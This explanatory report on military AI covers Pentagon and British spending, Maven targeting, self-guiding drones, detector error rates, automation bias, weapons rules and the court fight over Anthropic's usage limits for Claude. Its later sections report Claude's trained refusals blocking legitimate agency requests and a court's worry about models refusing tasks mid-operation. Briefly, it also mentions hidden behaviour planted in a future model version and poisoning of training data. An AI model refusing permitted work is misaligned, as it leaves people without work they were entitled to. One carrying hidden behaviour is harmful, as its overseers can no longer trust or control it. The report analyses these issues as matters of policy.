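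Computing power is short everywhere. Stanley said that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and wants offices to choose models of the right size for each job. A small model can usually sort a list of spare parts, for example, at a fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Choosing models this way somewhat contradicts the instruction to give everyone the newest one.

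Training hasn't kept up either. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses and there was a waiting list, while officials counted 1.5 million users.

### The budget Congress has yet to approve

The Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, would greatly increase AI spending. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, of which $46 billion would go to a multi-year "AI arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives a lower figure for supercomputers and their infrastructure, so the $46 billion probably covers other things too.

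Drones would get almost as much. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, the DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received in 2026. Only $1 billion of that is in the ordinary budget. The remaining $53.6 billion is exactly the sum officials quoted for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", according to DefenseScoop, so adding the $54.6 billion and $53.6 billion figures would almost certainly count the same money twice. Much of the money would buy aircraft, boats and motors that contain little AI.

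The rest of the drone money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Pentagon is requesting $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion total through reconciliation. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* includes $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in that $350 billion.

In August, three of the four congressional defence committees had finished their versions of the budget, and none had dealt with the $350 billion, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). Members were discussing a smaller package. By 3 September, Congress had passed neither the annual defence policy bill nor the spending bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The request is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but the 240-fold increase is proposed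 rather than actual growth.

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are much smaller. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much greater use of AI and autonomy in the armed forces. Its main project in this area is a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, so that, for example, a ship could pass a target to a drone. The government promised more than £1 billion for it and aimed to deliver it in 2027.

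Britain's total spending on military AI is harder to estimate. The Cabinet Office puts spending on the armed forces at £298 billion over the next four years, but that covers everything from wages to submarines, and AI is often part of a larger contract. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded one of the biggest known AI contracts, worth about £240 million, to the American company Palantir for software that analyses data and supports military decisions.

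Ministers also want British suppliers. On 2 December 2026 they named the first two winners of a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer for small British AI firms, which keep the intellectual property they create. Arondite won £3.1 million to extend Cobalt so that the armed forces can change AI models without replacing the underlying systems. The Pentagon's experience shows why this is useful, since it spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's models from its classified systems. The other winner, Doubleword, gets £2 million over 18 months to give government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of running them. Doubleword's work is for government generally, so only part of the £180 million is defence money.

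The two awards make up less than 3% of the scheme, and Arondite's is worth about an eightieth of Palantir's contract. Small contracts can still matter to a company with 80 employees, particularly if they lead to larger orders. But these contracts won't make Britain independent of American AI, because Arondite connects models that other companies train.

In March 2025, NATO also agreed to buy a version of Palantir's Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. Officials said the purchase had taken only six months. NATO owns few forces itself, so the system serves its commanders and their staff, while each member country decides what AI to give its own troops.

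## How does AI take part in choosing and striking targets, and how reliable is it?

The Pentagon's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a small experiment with drone video. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine officer behind the idea, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. Lawfare recounts that the resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. That was enough for the deputy defence secretary to approve Project Maven in April 2017. Google worked on it first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

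Maven now does much more than recognise objects. Defense One (2026) lists command and control, target intelligence and battle damage assessment among its components.

### One target, from sensor to damage report

Suppose a lorry carrying a missile launcher has parked beside a wood. A satellite photographs the area and a drone films it. Radar can see through cloud, and an infrared camera may pick up the warm engine. A narrow detector finds the lorry in these images and labels it a missile launcher. The software can also compare new images with old ones to show that the lorry wasn't there yesterday.

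Maven then combines the detection with other information, drawing on more than 150 sources, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. A radio message intercepted at the same spot would make the label "missile launcher" more credible. But if the software places the message 300 metres off, it may link the message to a civilian lorry. Maven shows the result on a map that outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue.

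An analyst checks the evidence and decides whether to propose the lorry as a target. Maven then helps find a way to strike it. In a Pentagon demonstration described by Al-Monitor (2026), the software turned a detected threat into a targeting workflow, assessed the available forces and gave a commander options. Much of this step may not need machine learning, since ordinary software can rank aircraft by distance and fuel.

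The commander has to decide whether the lorry is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The steps after that decision can happen with almost no human involvement. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that once a human operator approves a target, Palantir's software can connect the sensor to the weapon that will fire. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet.

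After the strike, an analyst uses new sensor data to judge whether the launcher needs to be hit again. This check can also reveal a mistake, but not reliably, because a picture of a burnt-out lorry shows a hit but often not what the lorry was carrying.

Language models were added to Maven later and suit work that involves text, such as summarising intelligence reports or answering an analyst's question in plain English. Anthropic's Claude did this work until the Pentagon replaced it. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, Vincent reported. Michael gave no accuracy figures.

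Image detectors and language models fail in different ways. A detector may mistake a milk tanker for a missile launcher, but an analyst can look at the image and disagree. A language model summarising reports may mention a missile unit that appears in none of them, and the analyst will notice only by checking the summary against the reports.

### Maven's spread, and its European relatives

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). James Mazol, Michael's deputy, attributed the growth to the war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the budget. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven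 available service-wide*).

NATO's commanders and their staff use their version for intelligence, planning and targeting, but the member governments that lend forces to an operation can restrict what those forces attack. A target on NATO's map may therefore still need approval from a national government.

Britain's Digital Targeting Web is meant to link sensors and weapons across all the armed services. The army tested an early contribution to it, Project ASGARD, on an exercise in Estonia in 2025. These links should save time, but they also let mistakes spread. If a drone's detector mislabels a vehicle, the wrong label may reach a ship whose crew never saw the image.

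### What is documented about the operations of 2026

US officials have confirmed that the military used AI in the war with Iran, but have said little about how. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said his forces were using a variety of AI tools to sift large amounts of data in seconds. He said people always made the final decision to strike. Cooper didn't name the tools, but according to Sandboxx, Maven was almost certainly one of them.

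In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 342 a day. He called the result "magic on the battlefield", but didn't say how many of the targets Maven had found, how many had been chosen by people before the war began, or how many turned out to be wrong.

Press reports describe a larger role for AI. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement in June that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI". Both could be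 true if specialists made the final list and considered the software's suggestions alongside other information, but the list would then not be fully independent of AI.

A strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, has become central to the debate over AI targeting. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed the strike on outdated targeting data. That finding doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school, but it does point to a weakness that better detectors wouldn't fix. A system that draws on an outdated record can quickly pass the error on to everyone who uses it.

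### Drones that guide themselves

Maven helps people in headquarters, whereas a self-guiding drone has its detector on board. The war in Ukraine has sped up the development of self-guiding drones because both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A pilot is most likely to lose the link in the last seconds before a strike, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings block the signal.

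Terminal guidance lets a drone steer itself in the last seconds of its flight, even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. A small onboard computer finds the marked object in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. A simple tracker follows a pattern of pixels without identifying the object, so it can lose a tank behind smoke or drift to a similar vehicle nearby.

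Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her estimate is some of the best evidence that AI improves a weapon in combat, but it measures only whether drones reach the targets people have chosen, not whether those targets were well chosen.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their route without a signal, pick out and prioritise targets within the group, and detonate on impact.

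Russia may have gone further with the V2U, an attack drone first reported in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. That is an enemy's account of the drone's capabilities, and it is much harder to establish what a drone did on a particular flight. Analysts had the same trouble with the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described it attacking retreating forces without a data link, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously.

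Weapons that pick their own targets are older than modern AI. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect enemy radars and dive on them. Radars emit distinctive signals, so the Harpy's task is far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

The American company Anduril built its Altius drone so that it could carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. This safeguard is partly the user's choice, and the user could change it without buying a new drone.

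### Why a 95% detector can usually be wrong

A hypothetical district has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A detector correctly classifies 95% of the military vehicles and 95% of the civilian ones.

| | Actual number | Flagged as military | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged vehicles, or 16%, are military. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer: 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16. The share is low because there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, so most of the flagged vehicles are civilian even though the detector wrongly flags only a small share of civilian vehicles.

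If the same detector is used on a front line where half the vehicles are military, 95% of its flags will be correct. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports where the detector was used. A system that performed well over open desert could produce mostly false alarms over a city.

Operators can make each flag more likely to be right by requiring a higher score before the software flags a vehicle. This might cut false alarms to one in every thousand civilian vehicles, but also mean that the software caught only 70 of the 100 military ones and missed the other 30. About 80 flags would then remain, and 88% of them would be right.

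They can also add a second check. If another source is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 78% of the vehicles that both sources flag will be military. Such independence is hard to achieve. Two detectors trained on similar pictures may both mislabel the same tanker as a launcher, and an analyst who sees the first detector's label before looking isn't independent of it either.

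### Evidence from the field

Armed forces publish few error rates. One set of figures came from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which has used Maven in repeated exercises. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow. Developers have had more than two years since then to improve the models. The figures also leave out false alarms, so they aren't enough to repeat the calculation above, but they do show that a change in the weather can make a detector much less accurate.

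Maven can also detect things that people miss, with bad results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, revisits the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State. While most American surveillance was focused on his compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said he was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

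If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, but a person misjudged what the vehicle was doing there.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017. He found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose afterwards. It is unclear whether Maven caused the rise, because the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified. Still, his finding counts against claims that a reduction in harm is already proven.

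None of this evidence covers an enemy who tries to fool the detector. A pattern painted on a vehicle can make some models misidentify it, and a saboteur who tampers with training data can teach a model to ignore one kind of tank. Such attacks are easier to design if the attacker has a copy of the model's weights. Researchers have shown that many of them work in laboratories, but know much less about whether they work on a moving vehicle in the rain, filmed by a camera the attacker doesn't control.

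The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a programme named SABER to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems in realistic trials, with methods that range from physical disguises to hacking and electronic warfare. The results should be more useful than a laboratory score, because they would apply to the whole system, including its sensors and operators. DARPA will probably keep many of them secret, since a list of disguises that work would help an enemy.

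### When people trust the machine too much

Human approval reduces errors only if people sometimes disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. They had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. The study varied how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

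People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. How far people relied on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from the survey participants. That seems too confident, because soldiers train for such tasks and work under fear and time pressure. But the finding about partial knowledge is worrying for Maven, which gained 50,000 users in under nine months, many of whom presumably know only a little about AI.

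In 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents during military operations that killed three people, partly because its automated tracking and identification failed. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice also favoured leaving the system on its automatic settings.

More accurate software could make the problem worse. A reviewer who sees five false alarms for every real target will probably stay alert, but one whose software is right 99 times in 100 gets used to agreeing and may approve the one mistake without checking it properly.

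### Precision and speed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) asserts that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". It gives no evidence, but there is a decent case for the claim. Tired and frightened people misidentify targets. A weapon that hits at the first attempt avoids missed shots that could land nearby, and Bondar's figures suggest that guidance can make such hits much more likely. A shared map can also show a planner that the building next to a target is a hospital.

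Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all seemed to confirm an enemy position twenty hours into a firefight. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

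Ramos nevertheless opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling which requires an understanding of intent that AI lacks and that more data won't provide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. That distinction is reasonable, since fewer civilians there means fewer false alarms. His story gives less support to his claim that only people can judge, because he misjudged the situation himself, and software given the same misleading reports might have reached the same wrong conclusion.

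Critics of fast targeting doubt that a human approval given in seconds corrects any mistakes. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The critics' best-known evidence is a 2024 report on Gaza by the Israeli magazine +972. It cited unnamed intelligence officers who said that a system named Lavender had marked people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

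Stanley's figure of 342 targets a day is weak evidence that each target was reviewed hastily. One person working around the clock would have about four minutes for each, but many teams work at once, and planners may have studied a fixed site for years. At this scale, however, even a 1% error rate would mean 130 wrong targets out of 13,000 in 38 days.

Both sides could be right about different commanders. When software saves a headquarters an hour, the staff can use it to check a target or to strike several more. The Pentagon could find out which is happening by recording how often approvers reject a proposal and how long they take. It could also plant wrong targets in exercises and count how many the approvers accept. If they accepted nearly all of them, human approval at that headquarters would be only a formality.

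### The rules in the United States and Britain

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that Pentagon policy doesn't use, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Its specific requirements depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

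| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person selects a target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while a person watches and can stop it | Not for defending bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against urgent attacks, if the targets are equipment |
| Autonomous | The weapon, with no further human action needed | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jamming |

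If a weapon needs the review, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches troops. One of the officials at the first stage is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth has also put in charge of clearing obstacles to AI. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or its intended targets can require a new review.

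The directive's categories leave gaps. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but in an example from Just Security, the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it's unclear whether a person still chose the targets. The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and systems that aren't weapons. Maven arguably isn't a weapon, although it may influence more strikes than any autonomous drone. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA either, which has used armed drones.

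Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The armed forces may not have proposed any weapons of the kind it covers, or officials may have found an exemption for every proposal. Congress has since included a section on notification when the Pentagon waives the review in the 2026 defence act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

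On 5 June Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee draft that would define in law what human judgement involves, including a way for operators to intervene and a record of how the system selected its targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and set up a register of failures and near misses. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

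The Pentagon is preparing to field far more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to start work by 1 October 2027. The command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

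Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, is broader than the American policy. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 as its directive on "dependable" AI, and it covers military AI in general, including targeting software and office tools as well as weapons. Project teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one, and could mean that a person approves every shot or that a person decides in advance where and for how long a weapon may search for and attack targets.

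## Who decides what a company's model may do in military hands?

Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 are rules that governments set for their own forces. A company that supplies a model can add its own limits. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after the company refused to give up two of its limits.

### What a supplier can control

The simplest limit is a contract term. Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits some uses of Claude. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

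A supplier can also limit a model's use by training it to refuse some requests, running separate filters, and deciding when to change or withdraw it. How well these limits work depends largely on who runs the computers that host the model. The table compares Anthropic's commercial service with Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies.

| Limit | Commercial service | Classified network |
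|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The maker can look for breaches and close an account | Still binding, but the maker can't see a breach |
| Refusals trained into the model | Work | Still work, because they are part of the weights |
| Filters and monitoring | Can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it | A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them and the monitor can't block anything |
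| Updates | The maker can replace the model | The maker can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it |

Anthropic's own staff say that once Claude is on a classified network, the company can't read users' questions, alter the model or shut it down, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A ban on surveillance therefore depends almost entirely on the customer obeying it. Anthropic can still refuse to supply newer models, which would leave the customer with one that falls further behind every month.

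Trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, while the company's limits on Claude's use were in force. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract.

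The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. In his January memorandum, issued during these talks, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

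Besides objecting to the limits themselves, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude was too dangerous to use. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

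Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

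The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". Two days earlier he had signed the memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party" and justified the designation.

### Two laws and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain defence work. Hegseth made his under two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system or "otherwise subvert" it. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose similar list ends with "otherwise manipulate". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

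In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the 2010 law deals with covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage.

Much of her ruling was based on how little evidence the government had. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon rules require the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one, while he was negotiating with the company. He warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government argued instead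 that the company might hide something harmful in a future version.

That second worry has some basis, since hidden behaviour that appears only in rare conditions is hard to find by testing. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On 3 September, Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

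In the Washington case, by contrast, the court refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the supply of vital technology during a war. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

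Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not over the company's opinions about regulating AI.

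Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the court had to ask "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

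The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. But the rulings differ on Hegseth's motive. Lin's best evidence is the timing, since her record does not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The majority's reading also fits some of the facts, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

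On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

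### The move to other models

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and said the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Maven and Palantir's other work had moved months earlier. The Pentagon therefore slightly missed its deadline, though Lin's March order may have made it less strict.

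Michael said the change had "been great". He thought the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind. Using several models also gives each supplier less bargaining power, because a company that objects to a use or raises its prices will be easier to replace.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published what the move cost. Contractors bore some of the expense. Their trade associations told the San Francisco court that members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the US drug regulator, which is unrelated to defence.

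Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because she had suspended most of the measures by then.

Some agencies kept working with Anthropic. In April, news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with the Pentagon really fearing sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that using a model to look for software flaws is much less risky than relying on it in combat, but Hegseth did not make that distinction in his public statements.

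### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The public knows much less about the other companies' terms. Hegseth's January order applies to every Pentagon contract for AI services, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are all on GenAI.mil, so their makers have presumably accepted some form of "any lawful use". Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". He was describing his alternatives in a negotiation, so his statement doesn't establish what each contract contains.

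OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo, later leaked, that he wrote hours after the Pentagon cut ties with his company. He was a competitor and had every reason to be angry, so the memo is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms. A technical safeguard is a reasonable idea. On a classified network, a trained refusal can stop a user where a contract term can't, but a separate filter works only while the customer leaves it on.

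Public evidence doesn't make clear whether Google or xAI negotiated any exceptions. Companies' terms don't necessarily reflect their employees' views. A group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

### Should an elected government have the last word?

Americans can vote out a president who misuses military force, but not Amodei. The majority in Washington relied on this principle, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. A more practical argument is that a commander with minutes to act can't wait for a company to approve an exception. If every supplier wrote its own limits, planners would also have to remember which software they could use for which mission.

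The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has no remote switch, so it couldn't cause such a shutdown on purpose once Claude was installed. But Claude could refuse a task because of its training. The Pentagon's pre-deployment tests use prompts resembling real work and should catch most such refusals, but they may miss some.

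The principle is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Anthropic accepted that and repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The principle is a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work, and government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order that.

The Pentagon had some reason to do more than cancel its own contract, because other companies had built Claude into products they sold to it. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors and that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned the problem.

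### Does the maker know better?

Amodei argued that Anthropic's limits came from knowing how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". This is persuasive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic said Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably, and a company that has trained and tested a model for months has seen failures that a customer hasn't.

But Anthropic can't see how the armed forces use Claude on classified networks, and it knows less than they do about combat. The Pentagon could also have taken the warning seriously without agreeing to a contractual ban, since Directive 3000.09 already requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. Anthropic had some reason to want a ban, though, because Hegseth had written in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", so a warning alone might not have changed much.

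A limit imposed because a model is unreliable should end when the model becomes reliable, and someone has to decide when that has happened. A fair contract could have specified a reliability test and an independent tester.

The surveillance limit rests mainly on a different argument, Amodei's claim that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully obtain a person's location records, purchases and public posts. Analysts could once combine these for only a few suspects, but a model could do it for millions of people. An "all lawful purposes" standard protects the public only as well as the law does, and the executive branch is usually the first to interpret the law, often in secret.

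In principle, Congress should update the law, but it is slow, and a company has to decide what to sell in the meantime. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company opposed, but it didn't settle the policy, and within about six months the Pentagon had replaced Claude in most of its classified work. A supplier's limit can restrain the government only if the other suppliers insist on it too or have clearly worse models.

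### The industry's objection

Technology companies worry about what the Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to do to them. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, says the ruling turns a defence against foreign cyber-espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that on the majority's reading, a contractor is already a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

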